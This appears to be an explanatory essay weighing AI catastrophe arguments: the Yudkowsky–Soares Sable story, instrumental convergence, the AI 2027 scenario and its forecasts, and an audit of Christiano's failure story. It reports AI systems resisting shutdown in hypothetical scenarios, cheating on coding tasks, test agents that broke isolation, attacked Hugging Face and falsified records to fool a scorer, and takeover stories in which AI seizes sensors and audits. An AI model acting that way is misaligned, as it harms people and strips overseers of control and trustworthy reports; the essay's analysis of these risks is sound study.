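*Why did you pick this setup?* lists three other ways the story could start. Researchers might make a breakthrough in how AI learns or remembers. Progress might stall for years until they find a better algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and people might patch each problem as it appears until, on an ordinary day, AI systems acting together could push humanity aside if they tried. Two people could assign the same probabilities to these beginnings and still disagree about how gradual progress would end.

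| How AI develops | Probability | Chance of catastrophe, first person | Chance of catastrophe, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough soon | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| A long stall, then a breakthrough | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Gradual progress | 40% | 95% | 20% |
| Overall | 100% | 95% | 65% |

The first person doesn't need to know how AI will develop. If the probability of gradual progress rises to 80% and the other two split the rest equally, the first person's total stays at 95%, but the second person's falls to 35%.

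If the overall chance of catastrophe is 95%, the routes that give humanity at least an even chance of survival can have a combined probability of at most 10%, since at 10% they would already account for the entire 5% chance of survival. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier essay, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, that few propositions about the future should seem forced, because the future is hard to predict. By that standard, the claim that nearly every route ends in catastrophe needs very strong support.

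Adding pathways does not by itself strengthen the argument, though Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one. If a hundred stories have a combined probability of 1%, they are little evidence about the other 99%. And if the writers decided beforehand that everyone would die, the stories' shared ending is no evidence about P(C|route).

### Where the chess comparison is weaker

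Chess is unusually well suited to predicting the outcome without the route. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that he can predict the result when the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays a weaker opponent because he knows Kasparov's goal and expects him to be strong enough to reach it. Nobody knows an AI's goals the way we know a chess player's. The book calls the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict", so predicting a conflict with people requires some other reason to expect one.

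The result of a game also depends on the starting position. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal put the chance of beating Stockfish in an even game at 1 in 1.3 million, then tested how large a handicap would change that. Titotal won easily when Stockfish started without its queen, won two games out of four when it started without its bishops, and lost about 20 games in a row when it lacked only a rook. An AI confined to one closely watched data centre might be worse off than Stockfish without a queen, while one that already ran the world's supply chains would start far ahead.

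Chess has fixed rules that both players know, which makes intelligence count for more. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the workings of evolution, yet they expect an AI that understands DNA to invent new forms of life rapidly. If even very clever predictors can't foresee some things, being cleverer is less of an advantage in dealing with them. An AI could make up for some of this by running experiments, but experiments take time and someone might notice them.

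### A reason to seek power, whatever the goal

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on an AI's particular goals if most goals lead to the same behaviour. Instrumental convergence is the claim that they do, at least in part. An agent that aims to prove theorems, sell shoes or cure a disease will usually do better with more money and computing power, and will achieve little if someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the claim in 2012. If the claim holds strongly enough, an AI will have a reason to take control from people however its developers trained it, and P(C|route) will be high for nearly every route.

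The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- goal realisation: power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them;
- goal pursuit: many intelligent agents are therefore likely to seek power;
- catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

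Only catastrophic goal pursuit would make the endpoint predictable, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The argument also has to show that AI systems will be misaligned in a dangerous way. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong in small ways. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored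 the chests.

These were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks language models understand morality too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not. This is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to give that kind of answer, and the answer doesn't show what a much more capable agent would do if it had the means.

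### Counting goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically by counting reward functions, which assign a value to every state an agent could be in. In a simplified case, an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. The states have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off has the highest value in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. With 100 states, it would do better by staying on in 99% of orders.

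The theorem covers agents that move between states over time. Suppose one action gives an agent every option that another action would, apart from a relabelling of the states. Then, if no other action leads to those states, at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best strategies would therefore tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

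Thorstad objects that keeping options open is very different from disempowering humanity, which might even close off options by leaving fewer people to deal with. He also shows that the number of states is easy to change. Suppose the developer replaces the switched-off state in the four-state example with 97 harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, and the agent can move among them but never leave. Now 97 of the 100 states are harmless, and the same method implies that most agents will choose to count sheep forever. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would treat all 97 as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which undermines the original result too.

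Counting the goals an AI could have has the same weakness as counting stories, because it ignores how likely training is to produce each one. Developers don't assign an AI's values at random. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do creates many more criminal arrangements of the numbers without making him any more likely to become a criminal.

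Thorstad's paper shows that the leading arguments don't establish the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A reader who accepts all his objections might, for example, lower P(C|route) from 95% to 40%. The outcome would then no longer be easy to predict, though a 40% chance of it would still be alarming.

### Whether today's AI is evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book presents almost no evidence about the motives that training produces. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, so they have a lot to lose if the world follows the book's advice. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader raised this point, and another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares and would struggle to raise money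 if they decided that the risk was low. These conflicts of interest are real, but they don't show which side is right.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, since no superintelligence exists to provide evidence. The book's online appendix lists some evidence, including models that chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares take these cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and all recognisably human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because people seize power too.

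Friendly behaviour is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it poor evidence of an AI's goals because companies train chatbots until they behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous and the coworker might be a poisoner. But people trust the coworker because people share food all the time and almost never poison it, even when they could. There is no similar record of AI systems that could have taken over the world and chose not to.

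Suppose a chatbot would behave well in ordinary use with probability 0.99 if training had given it good aims, and 0.9 if training had only taught it to act as though it had them. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds of good aims by only 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, but it doesn't support the book's theory either. Someone whose theory fits both good and bad behaviour, like an author who repairs the route whenever a link fails, gains no support from either and needs other evidence to justify a figure like 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the theory testable by predicting how often models will misbehave when they believe nobody is watching, and how that rate will change as models improve.

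The disagreement that matters most for the formula is about gradual progress. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on one strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between those two levels. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, when people will be able to find and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

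The book's appendix compares AI to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can know this, since dragons don't exist. A middle stage does give people more chances to learn, but whether gradual progress deserves 95% or 20% in the table depends on whether those lessons will still hold for an AI that could defeat them.

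### Hidden assumptions in clean stories

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he also has a commercial stake. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he takes the danger from AI seriously but denies that power-seeking makes disaster inevitable. He argues that people who say so mistake a vague argument about incentives, full of hidden assumptions, for a proof. He also says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. He objects in particular to the assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, and says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex.

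In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes a reply from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says theorists talk about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, but one that wanted a hundred different things would produce the same results. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it does not directly contradict.

This answers Amodei's point about narrow goals but not Thorstad's about the bank. An AI with a hundred goals unrelated to people is no safer for them than an AI with one such goal. But if one of the hundred is that humans stay in charge, and the AI gives it enough weight, the AI has a strong reason not to take over. So the number of goals doesn't matter, and the dispute is about how likely training is to produce that goal.

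Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In Stewart's view, a company should have to show that its work will not destroy the world before continuing it. That may be a good rule for deciding what to allow, but it doesn't change how probable the catastrophe is.

Amodei's own version of the danger is more modest. He expects some AI behaviour to be coherent and persistent, and some of that to be destructive, and writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". He then describes several possible routes, such as an AI copying the rebellious machines in science fiction, reasoning its way to a monstrous moral conclusion, or taking on a power-hungry personality.

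One commenter replied that Amodei's account is the over-detailed one. The commenter said he had made up specific stories about how power-seeking might arise in today's systems, conveniently in ways that Anthropic is mostly prepared to catch. According to the commenter, the general argument does not depend on such details, because an AI that does not tend to seek power will not be powerful enough for what people want from it, and even if it is, someone else can build a stronger one that does seek power.

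The charge is only partly right. Amodei offers his examples as alternatives, so adding another can't make it less likely that at least one of them happens. He also says there may be risks he has not considered. His list would do harm mainly if a company built safeguards against the dangers on it and assumed those safeguards covered everything else.

The general argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a very useful AI will seek power. Another commenter imagined a programming agent that understands that taking over the world might help it finish a piece of software, but just writes code because that is what its training shaped it to do. If agents like that can do most of the work people want done, an AI can be very useful without seeking power. Someone may still build a more dangerous one, but that prediction is about human recklessness and needs separate evidence.

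### Changing the details one at a time

Anyone can test whether a story's ending is easier to predict than its route by changing one detail and estimating how likely the catastrophe is in the new version. If the ending is easier to predict, most changes should barely affect that estimate. In titotal's games, a different first move would hardly have mattered, but removing the queen changed the result.

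AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how the video channel changed the Sable story in its own retelling. To bring Sable closer to current systems, the channel dropped abilities such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. But it set out to retell a story whose ending it already knew, so the video shows only that someone can tell the story without those abilities, not that the ending is just as likely without them.

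A tester could try changes like these:

| Change to the Sable story | Probable effect on the ending |
|---|---|
| Sable works on drug design instead of mathematics | Very little |
| Sable has to reason in words | Catastrophe is less likely if Galvanic reads the reasoning and the words reveal Sable's plans |
| The story starts ten years later | Unclear, since both AI and people's defences may have improved |
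| Several other AIs are as capable as Sable | Catastrophe is less likely if they would report Sable, but not if they would help it |
| Sable gives great weight to people staying in control | Sable has a strong reason not to cause the catastrophe |

The mathematics problems are only an illustration, but the prediction depends on Sable's aims and the absence of a capable rival, so a forecaster needs evidence about both. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% in the story as written and 30% if other AIs would report Sable, and that the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance of catastrophe is then (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 60%.

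The tester has to leave the rest of the story unchanged. An author who adds a rival AI and immediately has Sable win it over is only adjusting the route to reach the same ending. It would be better to give the altered opening to people who don't know the original ending and ask them what happens next, so that they work forward, as the 2025 scenario AI 2027 did.

Testers who change one detail at a time can miss safeguards that work only in combination. Suppose Sable can escape either by stealing a password or by persuading an employee to help. Fixing only one weakness leaves the other, so the ending stays the same, but fixing both would prevent the escape. Testers should therefore try some changes in pairs.

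Hopeful stories need the same test. If a story ends well because an engineer happens to notice a strange log entry, the tester should check whether it still ends well when the engineer has gone home early and misses the entry.

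## AI 2027 as a scenario written forward in time

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known AI catastrophe story written forward in time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in April 2025. If the errors of backward chaining came only from starting at the catastrophe, this scenario should not contain them.

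In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. By early 2027 the agents can do nearly all of OpenBrain's programming, and China steals the company's best model. Within about a year, the agents have improved themselves into a superintelligence and acquired aims of their own. Someone leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and in 2030 its AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending the company slows down, and humanity survives.

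### How the authors wrote it

The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

Writing the scenario forward in time avoids the most direct error of backward chaining, because nobody had to ask what must have come just before an extinction. But the authors started with expectations. In January 2024, when work on the first draft began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The story's timing followed that forecast. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the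 story's timing stayed the same. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year, and that moving the story "would be annoying".

The plot runs forward in time, but some of the research supporting it came after the story was drafted. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, described the order of work in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). The team finished most of its forecasts of computing power early and put them straight into the story. For the agents' aims, it listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. Later in the project, it produced its forecasts of when AI would automate research and how fast progress would then become. These mainly explained reasoning the team had already used, since changing the story's dates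 to match them would have taken a lot of work.

### The hopeful ending

The authors wrote the other ending only after finishing the race ending, because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Lifland described the exercise as asking what the future looks like "if we condition on success". That is backward chaining towards a good outcome, although the ending starts from roughly the same premises, so *AI 2027* uses both forward and backward reasoning.

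In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain uses a lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. The new systems turn out to be aligned, though its staff can't be sure that they are. The authors tried for a while to write a version in which a few months were not enough and things still ended well, but they could not make the politics realistic. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, who expects a catastrophe himself, found "wildly optimistic miracles" in this ending and called it an exercise in hope.

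The authors' difficulty is some evidence that safe paths are rare, but people also struggle to write stories about things they have seldom imagined. Lifland said the scenario also has two endings because a single one might have made the authors seem more confident than they were.

### Why likely steps make an unlikely story

Writing forward can also mislead, because an author who picks the likelier possibility at every step can still produce a story that is probably wrong. Lifland illustrated this with a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The author would leave it out every time, but the chance that nothing extraordinary happens over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is only 0.97^33, or about 37%. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, although critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

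One reader wrote a story with plenty of them. *an optimistic 2027 timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi, accepts most of the technical assumptions but adds a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests, which delay superhuman AI until after 2030. The authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. If each of three such shocks has a 30% chance, they pointed out, none of them belongs in a story made of likely events, yet at least one will probably happen. Assuming the shocks are independent, the chances are:

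| Number of shocks | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| One | 44.1% |
| Two | 18.9% |
| All three | 2.7% |

The original scenario corresponds to the top row and Yitzi's to the bottom one. A future without shocks is more likely than any other combination, since a crash with no war or unrest has only a 14.7% chance. But two in three futures contain at least one shock. These two facts explain why Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" but conceded that adding a few weird events would make it less likely to come true in detail.

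Stories without surprises also usually move too fast. Harms attributes this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect a project to finish too early because they picture each stage going normally. Suppose a project has five stages, and each independently takes 6 months with probability 0.7 or 18 months with probability 0.3. Someone who assumes the more likely length for each stage will predict a total of 30 months. The project finishes that quickly only 17% of the time, and takes 48 months on average. A surprise such as a hardware breakthrough could also speed AI up, but Harms thinks such surprises cannot save as much time as strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation would add.

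### The most likely year and the median year

The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year, the single year in which they thought AGI, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, was most likely to arrive. A modal year can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, a forecast of 2027 has an 80% chance of being wrong. The median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, tends to fall later than the mode because AGI could take decades longer than expected but cannot arrive before today.

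| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many readers instead took it as a prediction for 2027. When the forecasts lengthened in late 2025, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new medians, which made Kokotajlo's forecast seem to have moved by three years when his median had moved by about two. In November 2025 the authors added a note about the difference to the scenario's web page.

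### Did they reason backward after all?

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* also expects rapid progress, but calls the scenario "more like a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen", meaning a runaway increase in AI's abilities. The reviewer points to a series of assumptions that all lean the same way. In the scenario, AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineers makes research five times faster, and later systems make it 25, 250 and then 2,000 times faster. The reviewer thinks the first of these would speed research up by between 20% and a factor of three, because AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not programmers. The reviewer also doubts that American leaders would be jubilant about upsetting the nuclear balance with China, and that the leading company would have $120 billion in revenue by mid-2027, given that OpenAI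 expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029.

A series of generous assumptions does not show that anyone worked backward. People who expect fast progress will favor it in their assumptions at every step, even when they write strictly forward, and their small errors multiply. The forecast is equally unreliable either way, so checking the assumptions is more useful than guessing at the reasoning behind them.

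One such check is to change a model's starting point and see whether its answer changes. The critic Peter Johnson complained that the trend in one of AI 2027's two timeline models was so steep that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years. A model like that has the same fault as a story whose ending stays the same however the earlier steps are corrected. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built in the trend in a "quick-and-dirty way", but argued that the trend was never meant for arbitrary starting points and that its other model had influenced the forecast more. The blogger titotal criticised the models at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland accepted some of the points and promised changes, and in July 2025 his median moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

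Steve Newman, another critic, objected that research can become 250 times faster only if nearly every part of it does. If a tenth of the work cannot go faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold. The project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that no such tenth would remain once AI surpassed the best human researchers at everything. He also argued that better judgment about which experiments to run could make the same computers more than 100 times as useful, though he agreed that a shortage of computing power might still matter a great deal. His figure of 100 comes from extending the differences between ordinary and excellent researchers far beyond the human range, where there is no data.

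Other critics object that too many things have to happen as described, so that one slower or weaker step makes everything after it far less likely. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post, finds the basic elements individually plausible and the scenario as a whole unlikely. By the chain rule, that is right about the story, which AI 2027 presents as one of many possible futures. How much the objection lowers the probability of the endpoint depends on what happens when a step fails. A market crash might only delay superhuman AI. Lifland gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the aims that the agents acquire in the story, where they come to want things like power and resources for their own sake. But if many other aims would also lead to a takeover, their low probability barely reduces the risk. He considers a bad end overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything, with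 the biological weapon as just one mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about Sable, and it needs the same evidence about which aims training produces.

### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo had written a scenario of this kind before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI year by year. He correctly predicted that models would reason in written steps, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports. Alexander lists three mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.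 Two of these mistakes placed events too late, so writing forward does not always make a scenario too fast.

This record is impressive but selected, since many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and the post became famous because it did well. Jan Kulveit has bet the AI Futures Project that the newer scenario will be less accurate than the old post. Kulveit loses $800 if the scenario is at least as accurate by April 2028 and wins $100 if it isn't, so the bet makes sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning. In its announcement, the project joked that it was practically giving Kulveit the money.

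In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
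| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure of 65% rises to 75% or 84% if each prediction, rather than each category, is given equal weight. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace AI 2027 was meant to predict, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts noted that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's boost to AI research, on which the rest of the plot depends, was 17% of the prediction. The reply there was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

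By July 2026, preliminary data had raised the authors' overall estimate to about 75%. That is still slower than the scenario, as the planning fallacy would suggest, but forecasters who didn't write stories mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

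### The reversal of November 2026

The authors' timelines began to shorten again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change in August.

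Then, in November, the evaluation group METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that scores on a set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. It also judged that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

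Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). That would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, as they define it, will arrive before 2028.

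The update relies heavily on one investigation of one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed at both ends of that range, AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.6 times. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. This reading is not independent support, since Cotra works at METR, though not on this investigation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the post. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from many people who shortened their forecasts and many others who remain sceptical.

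If superhuman AI does arrive in 2027, the story will have been closer to the truth than the authors' numerical model. In August, the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. But a story that leaves out delays will look accurate whenever progress is surprisingly fast, so a correct date would only partly vindicate the method.

### What the record cannot test

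AI 2027's forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its authors warn that the forecast is much less certain after that, once AI starts to speed up its own development. They think progress from there to AI that surpasses people at everything could plausibly be five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

The two endings share the same history until the committee votes in late 2027. Every prediction graded so far belongs to that shared history, so even a perfect score would not favour extinction over survival. The assumptions that separate the endings are still untested, including whether the agents acquire lasting aims of their own and pass them on to their successors, whether officials race on despite the warning signs, and whether people can still take back control. The hopeful ending also depends on the untested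 assumption that a few months of work on a safer design would be enough.

Timing does affect the risk indirectly. Harms recalls Kokotajlo saying that he would be much less pessimistic about a superintelligence built after 2030 than one built before then, and Harms agrees. Someone who thinks extra years would help should worry more after the November update, but how much more depends on the same untested links.

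The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against the scenario and found that most offers depended on whether AI would take off in 2027 or 2028. It said it would prefer conditional bets, of the form "if that happens, X will follow". Such a bet could test one of the scenario's later steps, for example whether a company whose AI does most of its research will catch that AI sabotaging safety work. A bet on the final step, human extinction, wouldn't work because nobody would be alive to collect.

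## How to audit a failure story link by link

Nobody can yet grade the links that separate AI 2027's two endings, and by the time anyone can, it may be too late to use the result. But a reader can audit a failure story now by breaking it into claims, estimating how likely each one is and checking the evidence for it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote a good story to practise on, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). It ends with a list of ways events could go differently, which saves the reviewer some work.

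### Christiano's story

AI systems take over running factories, warehouses, investment and arms procurement. People can no longer follow what the systems do, so they judge them by results, such as profits, popular products and success in war games. At first some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine. Developers respond by penalising fraud discovered later, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. The fixes work, and people become healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

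AI systems also build the sensors and run the audits, so people can check one system only by using another. No country can stop without falling behind its rivals militarily. People lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones. Eventually the machinery for detecting problems breaks down, and no report shows it. AI systems seize the sensors and data centres, replace the data with permanent good news, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

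In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these and did not offer it as a forecast. The product of the three figures, between 0.1% and 0.8%, isn't the probability of anything useful. The catastrophe does not depend on society being competent, because a less competent society could also lose control, and probably sooner. The bad outcome is also partly a result of alignment being hard, so the two aren't independent.

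### Writing the links as claims

The reviewer starts by turning the story into claims that could turn out to be false. "The systems that protect us become increasingly incomprehensible to us" is hard to check, because people already fail to understand much of the technology they rely on. It is easier to check whether auditors would catch a fraud that somebody had planted on purpose. Christiano's story then comes down to six links:

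1. By 2045, AI systems run most new factories, investment and arms procurement in at least one large economy, and people judge them mainly by results.
2. Those systems would cheat on the measures of success if they expected nobody to find out.
3. Auditors, whether people or AI systems, would miss most serious frauds that someone planted to test them.
4. Governments and companies keep the systems running anyway.
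5. The systems take control of the measurements and stop people from intervening.
6. People never regain control.

The year 2045 is arbitrary, but without a date the first claim could never be false.

This list omits most of the story's details. The catastrophe doesn't require drones, a Ponzi scheme or a rivalry with China in particular, although link 4 does require some strong reason not to stop. Christiano says it hardly matters how much the systems rely on planning or deduction. In his version, the systems want things to look good to people. They could instead care about the data that goes into their own training, or have some unrelated aim and behave well only until they have enough power. He thinks these versions lead to similar stories, usually with an earlier failure, so link 5 leaves the motive open.

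The audit has to keep the speed of change, even though speed isn't a link, because the story's ending depends on it. Christiano centres the story on a world that goes from "kind of weird" to unrecognisable in about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He thinks the story would be much scarier if the change were much faster, and significantly less scary if it were much slower, because people would then have time to solve the problems.

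Deleting details also makes the claims broader and therefore more probable. Once link 5 covers both hidden aims and a wish for good reports, adding hidden aims later as a separate route would count them twice.

### Estimating a link before reading on

A reviewer who knows the ending will find each step toward it more likely, so it is better for two people to share the work. One reads the story and writes out the links, and the other sees them one at a time and gives each a probability before seeing the next. Someone working alone can at least pause at each link in the next story they read and give it a probability before reading on.

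About three minutes into his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano suggested that AI would automate the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it. An audience member objected immediately, and Christiano answered "Great." An objection at that point is more useful than one at the end, because the objector is judging the step on its own, before hearing the rest of the story.

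Before choosing a number, the estimator should write down what else could happen, because explaining a plausible alternative makes the original story less convincing. At link 3, for example, rival companies' AI systems might expose each other's frauds for profit, or banks might refuse to lend to factories that no human can inspect. At link 4, a scandal might persuade two governments to inspect each other's systems, or a company might keep older machinery running in case it has to switch off the new machinery.

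The list should include steps people have already taken. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI would also tighten its safeguards after an incident of its own in July.

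These responses were quick, which counts against link 4. But an institute that pauses its own tests loses only some time, while in Christiano's story, a country that stops alone is "resigning yourself to military irrelevance". A reviewer could reasonably conclude that people respond well when they lose little by pausing, but would learn very little about what they would do with much more at stake.

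### Evidence that systems cheat

The reviewer then grades each link's evidence as seen in deployment, seen in tests, or argued only. Link 2 has more evidence than any other link, most of it from tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified output.

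These agents treated the measure of success as something to manipulate, much as the early systems in Christiano's story do. But the falsified outputs were small trials that were easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The attack hit a real company, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype not intended for release, so the attack belongs under "seen in tests".

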